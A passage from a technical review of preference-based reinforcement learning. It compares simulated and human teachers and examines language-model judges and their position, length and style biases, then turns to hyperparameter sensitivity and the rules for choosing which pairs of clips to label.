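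Luu and colleagues' comparison has five runs per teacher, enough for a rough check against chance. Their method starts with ten labelled pairs of clips. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns every clip into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar movements. The method then matches unlabelled clips to the labelled ones and copies the preferences across, which produces thousands of estimated labels.

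The first three rows of the table are scores on walking and hopping tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The other four are success rates for a robot arm. The last column gives the standard error of the gap, calculated from the reported spread between runs. With five runs each, a gap has to be roughly two and a half times its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

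| Task | Simulated | Human | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | +3.6 | 2.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | −6.9 | 4.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | −17.3 | 3.3 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 | 5.4 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | −1.7 | 5.6 |
| Sweep into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | −0.8 | 6.0 |

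"Medium-expert" data mix behaviour from an expert agent and a half-trained one, while "medium-replay" data contain everything a half-trained agent did during training. Only the gap on Walker's medium-expert data is clearly larger than chance would explain, at more than five times its standard error.

The last two rows of the comparison have the same simulated score, 57.6, and the same spread, 5.4. In the paper's main results, both scores are also 57.6, but the spread for sweeping is 7.4. The identical scores therefore seem to be a coincidence, and the repeated spread seems to be a copying error. The standard error above uses 7.4, but the gap for sweeping isn't meaningful with either value.

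The other six gaps are too uncertain to show that the teachers are equivalent. For opening the door, the results are compatible with human labels being about 11 points worse or 14 points better. In some of these tasks, the labels can also make little difference. When Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero, the agent still opened the drawer 61% of the time by staying close to the stored behaviour. With the benchmark's true reward, it succeeded 83% of the time. The true reward therefore added only about 22 points, so a gap of a few points between teachers would be hard to detect.

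On Walker's medium-expert data, the agent scored 90.8 with human labels and 100.7 with zero rewards, which suggests that the labels did not help. This may be partly because there were only ten labels, so a single pair on which the person and the program disagree changes a tenth of the data. Kim and colleagues used 100 human labels on the same dataset, and the agents trained with their three reward models all scored between 108 and 110.

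Averages over several tasks can hide differences between simulated and human teachers. Kim and colleagues also tested AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Their own reward model averaged 50.0 with simulated labels and 49.4 with human ones. But switching from simulated to human labels raised the score from 23 to 42 on one large-maze dataset and lowered it from 45 to 20 on another. Each change is more than three times its standard error, but they nearly cancel out in the average.

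Differences between laboratories can be as large as differences between teachers. An and colleagues retrained Kim and colleagues' method on the same human labels and scored 60 on Hopper's medium-replay data and 43 on Walker's, compared with the original 85 and 71. Their runs varied widely, so chance may explain part of the gap. Luu and colleagues found that no method worked with simulated labels on that Hopper dataset, even with large numbers of them, and used human labels instead. Yet Kim and colleagues had scored between 63 and 94 on it with 500 simulated labels, depending on the reward model.

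An agent's return with a simulated teacher poorly predicts its return with people on a particular task. Agents trained on human labels often perform about as well as those trained by a simulated teacher, but some have performed better, and others have had returns more than a third lower, as in Metcalf and colleagues' standing task.

### The ranking of methods

Checking a ranking takes at least two methods and both teachers. Kim and colleagues compared three reward models. The ordinary kind scores each step from the current state and action alone. The second also remembers what happened earlier in the clip. Their own model, Preference Transformer, has a memory too, and it additionally learns a weight $w_t$ for each step $t$. Instead of the plain partial return, the Bradley–Terry formula then compares

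$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ may depend on everything up to step $t$. A single moment, such as a robot falling over, can therefore decide the comparison. The table shows the average scores with simulated and human labels.

| Tasks | Ordinary (simulated / human) | With memory (simulated / human) | Preference Transformer (simulated / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.3 / 20.2 | 39.0 / 24.3 | 50.0 / 49.4 |
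| Walking and hopping | 79.6 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 71.0 | 80.1 / 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 / 72.8 | 73.4 / 68.7 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

In the mazes, Preference Transformer is clearly best with either simulated or human teachers. On the robot arm, the order is the same with both, although the top models differ very little. On walking and hopping, the order changes. With simulated labels, the model with memory leads Preference Transformer by 5.5 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 4.4, so there is no clear winner. With human labels, Preference Transformer leads by 12.7 points, with a standard error of 5.7, though the simulated results gave no reason to choose it.

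The authors provided the human labels themselves, which may have helped their method. Their instructions for AntMaze were to mark down a robot that had fallen over or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. Preference Transformer was designed to capture such events. The instructions are reasonable, and all three reward models trained on the same labels, but Preference Transformer's lead might have been smaller if the labellers had used a cruder rule. The maze results also need caution because An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their experiments, citing a crucial bug in its code.

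An and colleagues compared DPPO with two versions of Preference Transformer, which used different algorithms, IQL and CQL, to train the policy on the learned reward. On walking and hopping tasks with human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8, and the CQL version 62.2. With simulated labels, DPPO still had the best average. DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as with human labels, while the CQL version did much worse.

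In Cheng and colleagues' backflip experiment, RIME beat PEBBLE with human teachers, as it had with most simulated teachers that made mistakes.

In these few comparisons, clear leads in simulation held with human labels, but narrow ones did not. This gives some support to the common practice of using simulated teachers to find promising methods. However, a lead of a few points in a simulated benchmark gives little reason to expect the same order with people. The evidence is also thin, because it covers only a handful of methods and the researchers who proposed each winning method also ran the tests.

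### The effect of a design choice

Two methods can rank in the same order with simulated and human teachers, yet the gap between them can be much larger with one teacher than the other. On Kim and colleagues' walking and hopping tasks, replacing the ordinary reward model with Preference Transformer gained 0.5 points with simulated labels and 21.3 points (standard error 4.6) with human labels. In the mazes, the gains were closer, at 24 and 29 points respectively.

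Results may differ with real people partly because the simulated teacher, which compares plain partial returns, follows the ordinary reward model's assumptions exactly. A reward model that makes the same assumptions is at little disadvantage with such a teacher, so the experiment may not show the benefit of relaxing them. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the simulated teacher ranks an ant robot lying on its back above one still on its feet because the first is closer to the goal, while the person prefers the second. They found such disagreements common across their tasks and called for new benchmarks designed for preference-based learning.

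This suggests that simulated teachers are least reliable for testing features meant to deal with human judgement, such as memory, ties, or weights for striking moments. They should be more reliable for testing choices about the learning method, but An and colleagues' results show that this isn't guaranteed. Switching the policy algorithm from IQL to CQL has nothing to do with how people judge clips, yet it lowered performance by 5.6 points with human labels and by considerably more with simulated ones.

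Much of the standard design advice comes from experiments with simulated teachers alone. When Christiano and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time, a program gave all the labels. They found that agents do badly when all the labels are collected at the start of training. This probably holds for human labels too, because agents later reach situations that the early labels don't cover, whether a person or a program gave them.

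Their results on choosing pairs are less certain to hold with real people. Picking the pairs on which the reward models disagree can select many pairs of clips that are nearly equal in quality. An oracle labels these as accurately as any others, but people often can't, so the same rule may produce more wrong labels when the teacher is human. Testing this would require training agents with each of the two selection rules under each kind of teacher, which none of these studies did.

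## Can language models stand in for human annotators?

No benchmark contains the true reward for a helpful answer or a good essay, so a program like SimTeacher can't label text. Researchers instead give a language model a request, two answers and instructions on what counts as good, and the model picks one of the answers. A model used this way is called a *judge*.

A simulated teacher that works from a true reward makes only the errors that researchers build into it. A language model judge makes errors of its own, and researchers can learn how many there are and which answers they favour only by comparing its labels with people's.

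### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated the whole process of training a language model on preferences. Their 13 simulated annotators ran on OpenAI models, five on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on the older Davinci003. Annotators that shared a model had different prompts, and two were told to favour long or short answers. For training, the simulation also reversed 25% of the labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for a thousand from crowdworkers.

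Before the reversals, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth person. The researchers had kept only human annotators who agreed with them on a test. They also dropped one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which slightly favours the simulation.

In the main test, Dubois and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA 7B, with several methods. They ran the test once with simulated labels and judges, and again with human labels and judges. The table shows how often each model's answers beat Davinci003's.

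| Method | All simulated | All human |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024: write 1,024 answers, keep the one the reward model scores highest | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration: train on answers selected this way | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME: train on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

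The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results, where 1 means the same order. That figure covers ten models, including GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which were bound to come first and last. Without the four models that the researchers hadn't trained, the correlation is 0.94. Only four of the remaining six models used preference labels. Those four ranked in the same order in both sets of results, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

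The size of the effects transferred less reliably. PPO gained 10 or 11 points over the starting model in both settings, but Binary FeedME made no difference with simulated labels and lowered the score by six points with human labels. The researchers also tuned PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model separately for each kind of label, and chose a value ten times larger for human labels.

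### Why the simulation needed noise

With human labels, running PPO for longer or letting the reward model choose from more answers helped only up to a point. After that, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the answers less. This is called *overoptimisation*, where the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The same pattern appeared with the noisy simulated annotators.

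A single GPT-4 prompt did not stand in well for human annotators, although it agreed with people at least as well as the 13 annotators did. When it supplied the labels, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. A developer who relied on this simulation would have chosen the wrong method and optimised for too long.

GPT-4 with a single prompt probably didn't produce overoptimisation because its labels were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy annotators and 10% for the single prompt. A reward model can imitate a consistent labeller closely, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. The random reversals in the noisy annotators' labels mattered most, because the 13 annotators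 without them didn't produce overoptimisation either.

However, the researchers chose a 25% error rate because it was the lowest they tried that made overoptimisation appear. They knew what the human data looked like and adjusted the simulation until it matched, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had estimated the error rate from people's repeated answers. Another task may also need a different rate.

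### Agreement with people since then

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April of that year. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, records which chatbot answers human experts preferred. Another, JudgeBench, records which answers are correct, mostly on questions whose answers can be verified. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, for five of the judges.

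| Judge | Released | Human preferences (MT-Bench) | Correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Judges have become far better at recognising correct answers, but hardly any better at predicting preferences. This may be partly because people's preferences conflict, so no judge could match them all. Norman and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, which makes it hard to tell how close the judges are to that limit.

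The same MT-Bench results look better as percentage agreement, which ranges from 79% to 85%. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the difference, can explain only part of it. If both answers win equally often, correcting 85% agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.70, well above 0.51. The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude.

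Other studies measured how closely people agreed on the same material. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work. Raters checked answers against specific requirements in *MKA* (2026) and against rules of conduct in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) collected scores for answers in eight Indian languages. The first three rows of the table are rates of agreement, and the last three are correlations between scores.

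| Question | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work meet this requirement? (*MKA*) | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Does the answer break this rule? (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Which piece of work is better? (*GDPval*) | 66% | 71% |
| Does the answer do what the task asked? (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Does it contain invented claims? (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.36 |
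| Is the language acceptable? (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Language model judges come closest to people on narrow questions with checkable answers. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, they reach 88% of the human level on whether an answer did what the task asked, but only 66% and 58% on the other two questions. The comparison includes only five judges and one checkable question, though it fits the pattern in Norman and colleagues' results.

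*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that model judges and people identify the same differences between answers but weigh them differently. On a set of mostly contested everyday questions, the majority of models agreed with the majority of people in 54 of 55 comparisons of specific attributes, but in only 13 of 22 cases on which answer was better overall.

Agreement with human annotators also depends on which model is the judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75% of comparisons between research plans, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched it on 50%.

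Some studies make language-model judges look better than people by comparing the judges with a majority vote but people with each other. A majority vote is easier to match than one person's answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the majority on 72% of comparisons between arguments, while two people agreed with each other on only 56%. If people split in the same proportion on every comparison, 56% agreement means a typical person sides with the majority about 67% of the time, which reduces the judge's lead from 16 points to 5. A fairer test in the paper leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the judge with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time, so a judge can sometimes match individuals even on a subjective question.

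### Order, length and style

*Position bias* means favouring an answer because of where it appears. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them and a small Llama model on 76%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs. It chose the second answer both times on 794 of them and the first answer both times on only one. Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias in the same model, so a test on one task doesn't show how biased a model will be on another.

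Asking a judge again with the answers in the same order can't reveal position bias. Two of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study had a strong position bias, yet they almost always repeated their verdicts.

Putting the answers in random order stops position bias from favouring one model over another, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If a judge picks the second answer regardless of quality on 20% of pairs, about half of those labels, or 10% of the total, will be wrong even with random ordering. Asking in both orders and discarding conflicting verdicts removes these pairs, but it doubles the number of queries. It also loses many close comparisons, because position bias is strongest when the answers are similar in quality (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The remaining verdicts can still differ from people's, so *DIAL* (2026) first estimates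 the effect of order and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the judges' verdicts with people's.

*Length bias* is harder to define, because people also prefer longer answers. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time, and its crowdworkers 62%. Even a modest preference can have a large effect once a model is optimised for it. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 with the reward model raised the average to 570.

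Length can also distort comparisons between models. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 61% of the time when its prompt asked for fewer than 1,000 characters. Without that limit it won 89% of the time, though with slightly different judges. AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard*, which grew out of AlpacaFarm, now reports win rates that control for length. This reduces the reward for padding but doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges, which is surprising because a judge whose preferences matched the crowdworkers' would show at least some.

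Judges may also favour their own style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recognised and preferred their own text, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text was. AlpacaFarm may be an example. Its judges, which all ran on OpenAI models, gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79%, while people gave it 70%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 61% and 53%.

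But the same judges gave Davinci001, another OpenAI model, a win rate of 24%, compared with 33% from people. The judges may have been more consistent than people, which would push win rates further from 50% in both directions. A cleaner test would compare texts of equal quality by different authors. Random ordering and length control don't remove a preference for style, and if judges prefer a style because it is familiar, a judge from another company may have the same preference.

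### Control tasks

A language model can label a robot's behaviour if someone first describes it in text. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) represented clips of a simulated robot arm as lists of coordinates and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare them. On a button-pressing task, its labels matched those of an oracle teacher only 58% of the time, and the PEBBLE algorithm learned little from them. Early in training, both clips usually show failures, which are hard to rank.

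Asking the model about each pair of clips in both orders and discarding conflicting answers raised the match to 65%. The researchers then had the model write an imagined clip that did the task better, and added it to the data as the preferred clip. This raised the match to 72%, probably because the agent improved and produced clips that were easier to compare. In the study, which involved no human participants, the method did about as well as PEBBLE with an oracle teacher across eight tasks, although it learned more slowly on some. It did poorly without the imagined clips, which means that much of its success came from the model's knowledge of how to do the task rather than its ability to compare clips.

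In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores a clip. Their method combines the scores for two clips into a preference label, with less weight on programs that give the two clips similar scores. Because each program scores one clip at a time, the order of the clips can't affect the label. On six simulated tasks, agents trained this way mostly performed about as well as those trained with a teacher that used the benchmark's reward. One version also used 15 comparisons from an expert to filter out poor programs.

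In a separate study, ten people described how they wanted a robot arm that feeds its user to move and commented on its behaviour, and the language models revised their programs accordingly. Participants were more satisfied with the result than with the original robot or with one adapted by a single language model. Neither this study nor Tu and colleagues' trained the same agent on human comparisons, so although they show that a language model can replace a benchmark's reward on some tasks, they do not establish whether it can replace a human annotator.

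### Ranking, screening and replacing labels

The main evidence for using language models to rank training methods comes from AlpacaFarm. Its results support trusting large differences between methods, provided that the simulated labels are about as inconsistent as human ones. They give little reason to trust a lead of a few points, because the study covered only four preference-based methods and one small model.

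Language model judges are more dependable for checking answers against specific requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, when experts decided that a research plan failed a requirement, the three model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The models were also stricter than the experts, so people should check the answers they reject. General questions about which answer is better still need human labels, especially if they depend on taste or local knowledge.

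Models trained only on a language model's labels perform measurably worse than models trained on human labels. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge PPO models trained on different labels. The model trained on human labels won 55% of its comparisons with Davinci003, and the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The starting model won 44%, so GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. The model trained on labels from the noisy annotators won only 43%. The noise made the simulation realistic, but it also made the labels worse for training a model that people would use.

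That last result also shows how a shared bias can hide a failure. PPO training on simulated labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared the outputs, but produced no improvement when people did. The simulated judges were the same 13 annotators that had supplied the training labels, without the random reversals, so both training and evaluation rewarded anything they liked, even if people didn't.

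Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to share preferences. On pairs of health answers, Mukherjee and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.45 between judges but only 0.13 between judges and people. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on human labels. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that collecting more verdicts from the same judges doesn't remove systematic bias either.

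A small human evaluation would have revealed the failure in AlpacaFarm. With 400 human comparisons per model, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a ten-point improvement from no improvement. At the rates Dubois and colleagues paid, those comparisons cost about $120 per model.

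## How much do settings matter when agents learn control tasks from preferences?

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms already have many settings. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 in DQN, from 2015, and 25 in its 2018 successor, Rainbow, excluding those that define the size and shape of the networks. A preference-based method has all the settings of the algorithm that trains its policy, plus several for collecting labels and fitting the reward model.

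### Settings specific to preference learning

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | The teacher sees too little to judge | One label covers many steps, and it is unclear which of them mattered |
| Total labels | The reward model has to guess about most behaviour | Labelling takes too long |
| Labels per session | The reward model changes little after each session | Many labels go to clips of an agent that will soon be out of date |
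| Steps between sessions | New clips look much like the last ones | The agent trains for a long time on a faulty reward model |
| Number of reward models | Their disagreement is a crude guide to uncertainty | Training takes longer |
| Training time of the reward model | The model misses part of what the labels contain | The model memorises individual labels, including wrong ones |

The seventh setting is the rule for choosing which pairs to label. Random choice uses some labels on pairs with an obvious answer, while a rule that looks for uncertain pairs depends on the reward model estimating its own uncertainty accurately.

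It is hard to change one of these settings without changing something else. Suppose a method collects $N$ labels in total, $n$ per session, with $K$ steps between sessions. Labelling then ends after about $KN/n$ steps, which is 200,000 steps for 1,000 labels, 100 per session and 20,000 steps between sessions. Halving the session size extends labelling to 400,000 steps, so an experiment that varies session size also varies how long the agent receives feedback. That duration can matter a lot. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the agents trained on human labels fell behind only after labelling had stopped.

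Settings also interact through the training loop. Each feedback session changes the reward model, the new reward changes the policy, and the policy determines what behaviour can appear in the next pairs. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a high score to a robot that slides along on its knees. If the next session comes soon, the teacher sees the sliding and marks it down. If it comes 30,000 steps later, the robot has had plenty of time to get better at sliding. And if the method only asks about uncertain pairs, the teacher may never see the sliding, because the reward models give it the wrong score with high confidence.

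Clip length also affects the scale of the learned reward. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference with 95% probability when two partial returns differ by 2.9. Over 50 steps, that takes an average difference of only 0.06 per step, but a one-step clip needs the full 2.9. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues limit the learned reward to between −1 and 1 per step. Two one-step clips could therefore differ by at most 2, which would cap the predicted probability at 88%. PEBBLE's policy algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, and a change in the reward's scale can upset the balance between the two.

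*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* avoids this dependence on clip length by averaging over the clip instead of summing. Its method, which also has no reward model, first learns a numerical description of the environment from unlabelled behaviour, then searches for a list of a few hundred numbers that best explains the preferences. As long as the description stays fixed, the search problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The paper found this step too limited by itself, so the full method also adjusts the description to fit the preferences and loses that guarantee.

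### Measuring sensitivity

To find out how much an algorithm relies on tuning, Adkins and colleagues compare two scores. They call a complete choice of values a hyperparameter setting; "configuration" is used here to avoid confusion with a single setting. The first score is the algorithm's average when it uses the best configuration for each task. The second is the average of the one configuration that does best across all tasks. The difference is the *hyperparameter sensitivity*,

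$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h),$$

where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the score of configuration $h$ on task $e$, and $|E|$ is the number of tasks. Because returns on different tasks aren't comparable, Adkins and colleagues first rescale them. On each task, 0 is the 5th percentile of all the results they observed and 1 is the 95th.

Suppose researchers try two configurations on two tasks:

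| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Best for each task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. If the researchers also try a configuration c that scores 0.8 and 0.75, the best single average rises to 0.775 and the sensitivity drops to 0.075. The algorithm hasn't changed, so a high sensitivity may only mean that nobody has found a good compromise yet.

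The measure also needs many runs, because random error in the scores can inflate it. Suppose 20 configurations are equally good on two tasks, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On each task, the luckiest configuration will look about 0.187 better than it is. The luckiest average over both tasks will look only 0.132 better, because errors partly cancel. The measured sensitivity would be the difference, about 0.055, although the true value is zero. Adkins and colleagues ran each configuration 200 times on each task, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

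They applied the measure to PPO, the algorithm that trains the policy in PrefPPO. Many versions of PPO rescale some quantity during training, such as the robot's sensor readings or the estimated benefit of an action, and researchers had expected this to make tuning easier. The versions that raised PPO's tuned score also raised its sensitivity, while the others had little effect on either. The higher-scoring versions would have looked like plain improvements if only tuned scores had been compared.

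### What B-Pref tuned

Lee and colleagues optimised every hyperparameter separately for each environment, so they report only tuned scores. The table shows some of the values they chose for PEBBLE. The last two rows follow from their label budgets.

| | Walker | Quadruped | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Segment length | 50 steps | 50 steps | 25 steps |
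| Policy network | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 3 layers of 256 units |
| Steps between sessions | 20,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Number of sessions | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Labelling ends after about | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

The options for PrefPPO on the robot arm were four intervals between sessions, from 8,000 to 64,000 steps, and five session sizes, from 50 to 1,000 labels. These give 20 combinations before counting any other setting.

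PEBBLE's best settings differ between tasks, but a compromise like configuration c might do nearly as well on all of them, so the differences don't prove that PEBBLE is highly sensitive. Lee and colleagues don't report how PEBBLE performs on Walker with Quadruped's settings, or the reverse, so we can't tell from their results how much of the score came from tuning. They compared tuned versions of PEBBLE and PrefPPO, and PEBBLE's lead could disappear or reverse on a new task without time for tuning.

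### Which pairs to label

Lee and colleagues tested six ways of choosing pairs for PEBBLE on Quadruped, with ten runs each. One was random choice, and two selected uncertain pairs, based on either disagreement among reward models or predictions close to 50:50. A coverage rule selected pairs that were as different as possible from each other, and the last two combined coverage with uncertainty. The two pure uncertainty rules gave the highest returns. Coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

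With the Equal teacher, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, so picking many close pairs did not hurt returns when the teacher could label them as ties.

An uncertainty rule can lose its advantage when another part of the method changes. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had agents learn from a fixed dataset of behaviour, with labels from an oracle teacher, and trained the policies with two algorithms, AWR and CQL.

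One of their rules has seven reward models vote on each pair and picks the pair with the most even vote. This treats two models that predict 51% and 49% the same as two that predict 95% and 5%. Another rule, *information gain*, picks pairs on which the models are confident but disagree, so it selects the second case and ignores the first. The table gives average scores on two mazes, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

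| Rule | Small maze, AWR | Small maze, CQL | Medium maze, AWR | Medium maze, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.2 | 87.0 | 71.6 | 41.1 |
| Most even vote | 93.5 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 33.1 |
| Information gain | 89.2 | 100.4 | 71.0 | 115.4 |

The voting rule was the best of the three on both mazes with AWR, but worse than random choice on both with CQL. The policy algorithm can't have affected which pairs the rule picked, because the reward models finish learning before policy training starts. Either the two algorithms respond differently to the same errors in the reward, or the results are partly chance, since each score averages only three runs.

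Shin and colleagues also compared the rules using labels from six people. Each person labelled 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and each rule then selected 15 of them. On the scale used in the table, the agents averaged 83 with random choice and 81 with the voting rule, so the rule's 15-point advantage with the oracle disappeared. Shin and colleagues think a pool of 100 pairs was too small for selection to help. People may also have misjudged the close pairs that the rule tends to pick. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives some reason to doubt that selection rules tuned on an oracle will help as much with people.

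### How many labels, and when

Lee and colleagues tested three schedules for collecting a fixed number of labels during training. One used equal sessions, one doubled the first session and shrank the later ones, and one halved the first session and enlarged the later ones. With an oracle teacher, neither unequal schedule brought a big gain over equal sessions in most environments.

In the offline benchmark, Shin and colleagues varied the number of labels collected before selection begins. Disagreement between reward models means little until the models have learned something from these first labels. On the Cheetah robot, the voting rule beat random choice with 25, 50 and 100 initial labels, and its lead was largest at 50, where it scored 41.6 against 34.2. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels were too few to make the disagreement informative, and that 100 were enough to train a good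 reward model without selection.

Shin and colleagues also varied the number of labels in each later round. The voting rule scored 31.1 with five labels per round, 41.6 with ten and 32.5 with twenty. More labels should not make the agent worse, and they suspect that the result reflects other settings, such as the number of training iterations, which they had tuned for rounds of ten. This is a general problem with changing one setting at a time, because the usual value is likely to come out best if researchers have already tuned everything else to suit it.

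The Cheetah differences are also very small. The scores appear to be raw returns, and AWR earned about 4,100 on this robot when it learned from a half-trained agent's behaviour. In the test of initial labels and round sizes, the agents learned from a random policy's stored behaviour, and all of them barely moved forward. With three runs per score, it is hard to conclude anything from a ten-point difference.

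The same questions apply to online methods such as RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. RUNE adds an exploration bonus to PEBBLE. The agent earns extra reward for behaviour that the reward models score differently, so it visits situations where the labels don't yet determine the reward.

On six robot-arm tasks, halving the total number of labels lowered PEBBLE's average success rate by 0 to 20 percentage points. The 20-point drop, on a door-closing task, could be due to a single run. With half the labels, the five runs on that task averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four runs at 100% and one at 0% would give.

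In another test, Liang and colleagues reduced the number of labels per session from 50 to 10 on a window-closing task. PEBBLE's final success rate fell sharply, while RUNE's stayed high. The total number of labels also fell by 80%, so the test shows that RUNE can succeed with far fewer labels on this task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of session size.

Experiments also differ in how they reduce the number of labels. In Liang and colleagues' main RUNE experiments, a smaller budget means labelling stops earlier, so an agent may get no feedback on its later behaviour. B-Pref keeps the same number of sessions but makes each one smaller, so an agent gets feedback on its later behaviour even with a small budget.

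RUNE also adds a setting of its own, the fraction by which its exploration bonus shrinks at every step. Liang and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and reported the best results. The bonus halves about every 700 steps at the fastest rate and every 70,000 at the slowest. With 10,000 steps between labeling sessions, the bonus at the fastest rate is almost gone when the next labels arrive. The competing exploration methods received the same tuning, but plain PEBBLE has no such setting and ran with its original values. Some of RUNE's lead over PEBBLE may therefore come from having three attempts instead of one.

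### Clip length and the number of reward models

Adikari and colleagues found that clip length mattered more than how the pairs of clips were chosen. They trained LEMUR on Cheetah with 300 labels from each simulated teacher, using clips of 50, 35 or 1 step. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, and the agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them. In a separate test, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed gave only a small advantage over picking pairs at random.

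This comparison favours finding a large effect of clip length. The range tested, from 1 to 50 steps, is extreme, and because the number of labels was fixed, longer clips also showed the teacher much more behaviour. With 300 pairs of clips, the teacher sees 30,000 steps if each clip has 50 steps, but only 600 if each has one. A program labels both sets equally fast, but a person would need much longer to watch the long clips.

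LEMUR also limits which clips a selection rule can choose. Its published algorithm draws every pair from behaviour stored during the initial exploration phase, so no rule can pick clips of what the agent learns to do later. PEBBLE adds new behaviour to the pool throughout training, so selection may matter more there. The larger gains in B-Pref fit this explanation, though they come from a different robot.

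The number of reward models seems to matter less, but the evidence is weak. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE learned about equally fast with three, five or seven models on a door-opening task. RUNE solved this task in every run with as few as 2,000 labels, so a larger ensemble had little room to help.

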